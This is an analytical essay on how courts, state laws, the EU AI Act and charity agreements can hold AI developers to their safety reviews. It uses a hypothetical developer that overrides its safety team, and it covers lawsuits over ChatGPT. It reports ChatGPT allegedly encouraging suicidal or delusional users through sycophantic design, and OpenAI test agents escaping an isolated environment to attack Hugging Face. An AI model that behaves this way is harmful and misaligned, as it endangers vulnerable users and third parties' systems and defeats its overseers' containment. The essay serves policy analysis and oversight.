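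Musk wanted $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the reversal of the company's 2025 restructuring. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said there was ample evidence for a trial, as The Decoder's *Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heads to trial* reports. Just before the trial began, she dismissed Musk's fraud claims at his suggestion. That left claims that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use gifts for their intended purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them.

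OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to damage a competitor and had sued too late. Its lawyer also argued that Musk had given his money without conditions and therefore had no trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, although he said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. The time limit was three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives August 2021 as the cut-off for the trust claim.

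The jury's verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it as her final decision. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors didn't reach the claim against Microsoft either.

Musk promised to appeal, but the judge suggested he would find it difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He normally couldn't appeal while his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were pending, so he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims. By mid-August she hadn't entered one and he hadn't filed an appeal, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). In July she had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

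The case therefore didn't settle whether a donor can enforce an AI developer's mission. Traditionally, an attorney general enforces a charity's purpose. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's suit. He had instead negotiated safety conditions when he approved OpenAI's restructuring. For people who want OpenAI to heed its reviewers, those conditions are probably more useful than Musk's lawsuit, which concerned money and control more than any particular safety review.

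The time limit is a problem for any donor who brings a similar lawsuit. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, made a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 and restructured in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to point to, but may miss the deadline by waiting for clearer evidence.

### Before the first customer

A claim for damages requires harm that has already happened, so it is useless if the harm is irreversible. Nobody can sue after human extinction, as Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* points out. Courts also can't announce in advance how they will treat AI developers, because they can only decide the cases brought to them. If AI improves very quickly, the first cases may end too late to influence anyone.

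A court can sometimes stop a danger before it causes harm, but the hospital would have had to learn of Larkmoor's safety review over the weekend and then convince a judge that an attack by an unknown criminal was imminent. If Larkmoor had published the model for anyone to run on their own computers, users might already have downloaded it by then, and no court order could retrieve every copy.

Some dangers arise before an AI system is released. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The victim of such an accident can still sue for negligence or unlawful access to its computers. But product liability and consumer protection law offer little help, because the developer has not yet sold the system and may have told customers nothing about it. If a safety team recommends stopping an experiment and the company's leaders continue it, outsiders have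 nothing to sue over unless something goes wrong.

A developer can also cause harm by making its rivals hurry. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model its competitors learn from. A leading developer then tests its own model less carefully to stay ahead, and that model injures someone. The victim could sue the leading developer, but no court would hold the first company responsible.

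Weil's proposals would cover some of the dangers before release. Courts already hold people who use explosives liable for the damage even if they were careful, and Weil wants courts to treat the training of advanced AI the same way. Legislators could also require insurance before training begins, so an insurer would have to assess the risk before the model had any users.

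## Do safety frameworks and new laws make an AI developer's reviews binding?

Nobody yet requires AI developers to buy the insurance Weil proposes. But since January 2026 the largest developers have had to follow their own safety frameworks, published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find any. California passed the first such law, and New York and Illinois have followed. The European Union has wider powers, and OpenAI has separate agreements with two attorneys general.

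Suppose Larkmoor's chief executive released the model on Monday against the safety team's advice, and no criminal has used it yet. What anyone can do about the release depends on which law applies and, to a surprising extent, on how Larkmoor worded its own framework.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds and how it reviews test results and safeguards before deciding on a release. SB 53 doesn't set danger thresholds itself, and it doesn't require a company to stop when a model crosses one.

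If Larkmoor's framework promises not to release a model until the safety team confirms that the safeguards work, the company broke that promise on Monday and the state can sue. If the framework instead lets the chief executive decide after hearing the team's advice, Larkmoor has fully followed it. OpenAI's framework is closer to the second version.

Larkmoor's review may also fall outside SB 53, which deals only with catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A model's expert help with a biological weapon can count, but the law covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Larkmoor's team found that users could get help with hacking, which probably isn't enough. The discussion below assumes the team also found that the model could shut down a power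 grid by itself.

By the day of the release, Larkmoor would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It wouldn't have to publish the team's recommendation or the chief executive's reasons for rejecting it. It could redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and the details of an attack on a power grid would surely qualify. But it would have to keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

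Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company required to publish a framework takes in more than that in a day. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. The total could depend heavily on how a court counts violations, since the New Mexico jury's penalty against Meta was the sum of thousands of small penalties.

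SB 53 has no provision for ordering a company to withdraw a model. The attorney general could probably seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law, which lets him sue over business practices that break other laws, but this is untested.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Larkmoor would have nothing to report on Monday, because a release against advice isn't an incident. Even a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone is killed or injured, the harm is catastrophic, or the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might not qualify.

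A month after that hack, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though it had earlier lobbied against the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring and stronger security while developers are still training and testing their models. The head of an AI control company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be needed anyway.

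Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state gets some power to check. On this view, it is a little unfair to fault the law for not blocking Larkmoor's release. But Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs better independent assessment and fuller reports of serious incidents.

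### Staff who report an override

The attorney general is unlikely to learn that Larkmoor's leaders rejected the team's advice unless an employee tells him. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most of Larkmoor's safety team. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

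These protections are fairly strong for the people they cover. If Larkmoor fires an engineer after she makes a report, she can sue and ask a judge to stop the retaliation during the case. Once she shows that her report contributed to the firing, Larkmoor has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and share them with directors every quarter. If the team uses the channel, the board will find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

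The AI law's whistleblower protections don't cover an engineer who gives the report to a newspaper. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although AI companies often use outside testers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments left too few people eligible. An employee outside the safety team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. But if Larkmoor's framework lets the chief executive overrule the team, there may be no violation to report.

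New York's law has no staff protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous channel and monthly updates for the employee, although the law firm presents these as an advance on California. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors as well as employees, and sometimes people who go to the press, but would probably do little for someone Larkmoor fires in San Francisco.

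### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

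OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests, and experts including its Safety Advisory Group, had found that this model couldn't. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

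OpenAI's reviewers agreed with its leaders, so this wasn't an override. The dispute matters because OpenAI both wrote the rule and interpreted it. A court wouldn't have to accept OpenAI's reading, and SB 53's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, not a company's failure to follow its framework. But OpenAI can avoid another such dispute by rewriting the sentence, and other developers have a reason to word their own rules loosely from the start.

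The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating. Unlike someone who petitions a federal regulator, The Midas Project can't go to court over a refusal, so it may never find out whether anyone looked at its complaint.

Other officials have relied on older powers. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, though none of the new frontier laws was in force in Iowa. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, the front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet.

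### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Larkmoor's safety review would have been strong evidence of such a risk, regardless of the framework's terms. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

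The final law is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office could ask for more detail about decisions like Larkmoor's without new legislation. It can also pass incident reports to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

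Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its ban on false statements starts in January 2027 and most of its other requirements a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following its safety framework. The full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a redacted summary. California legislators considered a similar rule, to start in 2030, but struck it from the bill, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

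An auditor could read Larkmoor's internal emails and find the rejected recommendation, which the other two state laws don't guarantee any outsider will see. But the auditor checks whether Larkmoor followed its own framework, so the company could pass if the framework left the decision to the chief executive. The audit might also come nearly a year after the release.

Ordinary people can't sue under the Illinois, New York or California laws. Illinois and New York expressly rule it out, according to Wilson Sonsini, while California lets only its attorney general seek penalties under SB 53 but doesn't ban private suits as explicitly. Someone might therefore try to sue in California over a breach of SB 53 by relying on another law, but she would probably need to have lost money or property.

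### The federal challenge to state laws

All three laws could be short-lived. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but in an executive order on 11 December President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposal for a national law to replace many of them.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution already overrides the state law, or persuade Congress to pass a law that does. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was "absurd" for Washington to pass nothing and also tell the states to pass nothing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He would like Congress to adopt SB 53 as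 the national standard.

In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators granted a small part of this request. SB 53 lets a developer follow federal rules instead, but only for incident reports, and only if the state finds those rules about as strict as its own.

### The European Union

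The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents.

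Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code covers models that help people carry out cyberattacks, so Larkmoor's original finding would count under it even if the model couldn't attack anything by itself. Companies that sign agree to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying that judgment. The chief executive would still decide, but would have to give reasons to a regulator, much as a US agency gives reasons to a court.

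The Commission doesn't have to accept the reasons. It can demand documents and test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require Larkmoor to add safeguards or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, even if nobody has been hurt and Larkmoor has kept every promise in its framework. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkmoor's annual revenue is $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

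These powers are only a few months old, and the Commission doesn't seem to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model yet. The AI Office would need enough skilled staff to challenge a developer's own tests. The developer's report is mostly confidential, so the European public might learn less than Californians do about what Larkmoor's team found.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

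OpenAI's agreements exist because it began as a charity. In December 2024 it announced a restructuring plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and of California, where it is based, could object because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets.

A coalition of charities, unions and foundations pressed them to do so. On 9 April 2025 its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's assets from "private profit". Former employees and Elon Musk were also fighting the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta, defending the changes to its structure as a way to pursue its mission against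 profit-seeking rivals.

The coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, says it was a driving force behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's change of plan. OpenAI's own explanation gives this claim some support. But the campaigners' main advantage was that the attorneys general could block the deal. Northfield and Larkmoor were never charities, so a similar campaign against them would have had no official with that kind of power to petition.

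Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on conditions. The condition most relevant to safety reviews concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a small group on the nonprofit's board. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a danger and halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general also get advance notice of major changes to how OpenAI is governed.

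So at OpenAI someone other than the chief executive has a real veto, but it belongs to the committee rather than the staff who test the models. The committee has no duty to follow the staff's recommendations. At the time of the restructuring, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the board of the business. He told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but wouldn't say whether it had ever halted one.

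In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the coalition asked Bonta to reopen the agreement. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) argued that trial evidence, including Sam Altman's texts with Microsoft executives, cast doubt on the board's independence. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the board could properly oversee them. Such a review could also help safety, because people who hold a veto are less likely to use it against those they depend on.

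Bonta's office had already told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products and was hiring more AI specialists, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. His November suit names both the nonprofit and the business as defendants.

### Larkmoor's release under each regime

The table assumes that all the state laws are fully in force and that Larkmoor has signed the EU code. The last row also assumes that Larkmoor has made an agreement like OpenAI's.

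| Regime | Who learns of the override | Who can act | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public sees a summary of the test results; the attorney general learns the rest if an employee reports it | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation if Larkmoor broke its framework or misled people; perhaps an injunction under other laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but with no protection for the employee | The attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
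| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor, then the attorney general and the emergency agency | The attorney general | Much the same penalties as New York |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office sees Larkmoor's justification and can demand more | The European Commission | Safeguards, restriction or withdrawal in the EU, and fines of up to 3% of revenue |
| An agreement like OpenAI's | The safety committee, if staff or managers tell it | The committee; the attorneys general if Larkmoor breaks the agreement | The committee can halt the release |

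Only the committee could realistically stop the model before Monday. The attorneys general and the Commission would probably need months to investigate, and by then Larkmoor might have finished the safeguards its team had asked for. The penalty would then serve mainly as a warning to other developers, though $1 million is little to pay for a three-month head start.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

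A developer can also change its framework before it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep its safety measures ahead of their capabilities. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the pledge. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is serious.

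The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could be less safe. It had hoped that governments and rivals would adopt similar rules, but most hadn't. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular risk reports and safety goals, with outside experts reviewing some of the reports.

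Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when pausing puts the developer at a disadvantage, and that anyone in 2023 could have foreseen competition. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time that he understood the change but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable. It applies to almost any safety measure that one company takes alone, so it is a good argument for a law that binds every developer. But SB 53 wouldn't have kept the pledge in place. It requires a developer that weakens its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the state can't reject the justification. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same rule in Illinois.

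Anthropic may not have needed to use that procedure. In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate framework to comply with the law and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements about a voluntary policy, but a company can openly drop a promise without misleading anyone. Larkmoor could likewise keep its safety team's veto in a voluntary policy, leave it out of the framework it files under the law, and delete the veto the week before a release.

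## What have the lawsuits against AI developers shown so far?

People who sue AI developers have mostly relied on law much older than SB 53, such as negligence, product liability and public nuisance. By late November 2026 no court seemed to have decided whether a developer was wrong to override a safety review. The plaintiffs' allegations are detailed, and the companies have admitted some of them, but judges have ruled only on preliminary questions. When a company asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a plaintiff can get past this stage without proving anything.

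### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

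*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuit* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted banning Van Rootselaar's first account. The company later discovered that she had opened a second one. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege two employees reviewed the first account, believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm, and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI's leaders allegedly refused because the case didn't meet a "higher threshold" for a "credible and imminent" threat (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The company doesn't appear to have admitted that its leaders overrode anyone. It has confirmed that it thought the threat fell below its threshold for telling the police, but that doesn't establish what the reviewers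 advised.

If the allegation is true, this is the clearest override in any of the lawsuits against AI developers, because staff whose job was to assess a danger recommended a specific step and their superiors decided against it. The review concerned one user rather than a whole model, so it was much easier to act on than advice to spend three more months on safeguards.

OpenAI's leaders may still have had a defensible policy. Suppose reviewers recommended calling the police about 500 users in a year, and one of them later killed someone. Following every recommendation might have prevented that attack, but it would also have sent officers to the homes of 499 people who were writing fiction or venting. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real numbers, but discovery could reveal them, and they would help a jury a good deal. If the leaders accepted nearly all such recommendations and rejected this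 one, they would have to explain what was different about it. If they rejected hundreds, the dispute would be about where they set the threshold for calling the police.

OpenAI changed its policy soon after the attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the Canadian government demanded safety changes in February, after reporters revealed that OpenAI employees had flagged the account, and the company promised to notify the authorities about credible threats. How much this lowers the old threshold depends on what OpenAI counts as credible. In April Altman apologised in an open letter for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

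### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Families, survivors and witnesses sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed the company for 30 new suits at the start of September, saying it had walked away from mediation. On 21 September the province and the local school district filed their own suit, with eight claims that include negligence and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. They want OpenAI to pay punitive damages and cover the cost of the emergency response and a replacement school. There are now 41 suits.

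Besides compensation, the province wants a court order making OpenAI overhaul how it moderates and handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Point.md's *Autoritățile din Columbia Britanică au dat în judecată OpenAI*, which cites the BBC. Such an order would be a substantive correction, and OpenAI couldn't drop it as easily as a promise to a government minister. The province also criticises the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, for telling ChatGPT to "assume best intentions", and says OpenAI added a "red line" against violence only in December 2025.

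OpenAI says it stayed silent in 2025 partly to respect the user's privacy. The province answers that OpenAI already had her name, email address and approximate location. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with governments to protect the public, but did not require it to. The policy therefore undermines the privacy defence, although it did not oblige OpenAI to call anyone.

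In September, OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, arguing that the witnesses and records are there and that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This suggests that OpenAI may later dispute causation, since the families would have to show that a call in June 2025 would have led the police to prevent an attack eight months later.

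The plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who helped review the account was based in California. They also argued that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families could recover little more than funeral costs. The choice of court may therefore determine how much OpenAI has to pay if it did reject its reviewers' advice.

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing mainly that they had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the attack, had argued in October that OpenAI owed the same duty as a psychotherapist, because ChatGPT played that role for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

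California courts created the therapist's duty in the *Tarasoff* case of 1976. A man had told his therapist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman, and about two months later he did. The therapist had asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go, and according to the complaint the therapist's superior then ordered no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned the woman. These facts closely resemble what the Tumbler Ridge families allege.

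OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist". The company might win even if the judge accepts the comparison to a therapist, because California now limits a therapist's duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

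OpenAI also says that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The drop should help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, but it helps much less against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police in June, when its own reviewers were reading the messages.

OpenAI also raises the First Amendment and product liability defences, describing ChatGPT as a dynamic online service rather than a fixed, tangible product. These defences could end the case before anyone at the company has to testify about the reviewers' advice.

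The two sides also disagree about whether the chat records should stay sealed. OpenAI wants the full history sealed, partly because it says publication could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district say this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and they propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. On 17 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear the request to move the cases and a request from Dow Jones, publisher of the Wall Street Journal, to unseal the records.

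### Raine and the GPT-4o lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and that OpenAI had put profit before safety when it launched GPT-4o, the model he used, in May 2024. They also alleged that OpenAI had moved up the launch to beat Google and cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and that Altman had overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

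In July 2024 the Washington Post had already reported that some OpenAI employees thought the company had rushed the tests, and that one member of the team responsible said the schedule was squeezed. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. If the Raines are right, the company's leaders left their staff too little time to find out whether GPT-4o was dangerous, which is harder to prove and easier to defend than rejecting a finding that it was.

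The Raines would also have to show that a longer review would have made a difference. In 2024 OpenAI's safety framework concentrated on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and persuasion. OpenAI's staff could have spent another three months reviewing those risks without learning how the model would treat a distressed teenager over weeks of conversation.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This helps the family more than the dispute over the testing schedule does, because their son had long conversations with ChatGPT. But OpenAI did not admit that it knew about the weakness in May 2024 or that the weakness caused his death.

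The family amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its protections. They said that OpenAI told the model in 2024 not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user brought up self-harm, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide from the list of topics the model had to refuse. The amendment changed the case from one about carelessness to one about intentional misconduct, which could make punitive damages easier to win.

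The instruction to keep talking is defensible, since someone in crisis may take a refusal as rejection. A jury would need to know whether OpenAI's specialists had recommended the change or its leaders made it to keep people using the product. The published guidelines can't show which, but internal emails might.

In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had misused ChatGPT, that he had shown signs of being at risk for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The last point could help either side, because it suggests that the safeguards worked many times but also that OpenAI had a lot of evidence that he was in danger.

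### One proceeding for twelve cases

Other families brought similar suits that autumn. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' request to combine eight of them. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48. In four of these, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If a plaintiff proves that a defendant broke a safety law, the court usually presumes that the defendant was negligent, so the plaintiff doesn't have to persuade a jury of what a careful AI developer would have done.

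In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve cases into one proceeding, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs all complain of "sycophantic design", alleging that OpenAI built ChatGPT to please and agree with users even when they were delusional or suicidal. They also allege that OpenAI rushed it out without adequate safety testing. Combining the cases lets one judge handle the shared legal questions and documents, but the judge who ordered it didn't decide whether any of the claims were sound.

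A federal ruling in April was also procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court, and his sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit should end because of the state suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue, because whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm someone else is a different question from whether it encouraged him to harm himself.

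In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more lawsuits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month the parents of a Seattle engineer sued over advice that GPT-4o allegedly gave her about epilepsy medication. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that she died around 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI says its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care.

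### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first of these cases to produce an important ruling was brought against Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations with the app's chatbots.

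The internal warning Garcia alleged came from Google. Character Technologies' founders had worked there on an earlier chatbot, which Google declined to release because of safety concerns. They left in 2021 and launched their own. If Garcia is right, they avoided Google's safety review by starting another company. Google replied that Character Technologies was a separate business and that it hadn't designed or managed the app.

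Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided in May 2025, when she let Garcia's claims about the app's design go ahead. The National Law Review says the judge held that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that question remained open. Both are partly right, because the judge treated the app as a product for those claims, but only to decide whether the case could continue. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling.

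The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. So no jury considered what Google's reviewers had concluded about the earlier chatbot, or whether those conclusions should have put the founders on notice. Unlike the first Los Angeles social media case, which reached a verdict, Garcia's case left later plaintiffs with an encouraging early ruling but no trial evidence.

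### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, in what its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the first such suit by a state. According to AP (2026), he accused them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings, and said the company had suppressed the internal ones and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers. The 83-page complaint also covers addiction among young users, the collection of children's data without enough parental oversight, and violence and self-harm, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

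Florida's main claim is that OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting its product. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the state doesn't have to prove what caused any one person's death. But it will need the internal warnings themselves, and a press conference is weak evidence that they exist. No court seems to have ruled on the claims yet.

Uthmeier had already opened a criminal investigation in April, after officials read the chat logs of the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in late November OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss amended claims by survivors of the attack and victims' families.

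On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports long identical passages in the complaints, which the states had coordinated and prepared with the same lawyers. Many of the accusations resemble those against Meta, and Bernard and Hendrix suspect that Meta's August settlement encouraged the states to try again. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

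### California and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

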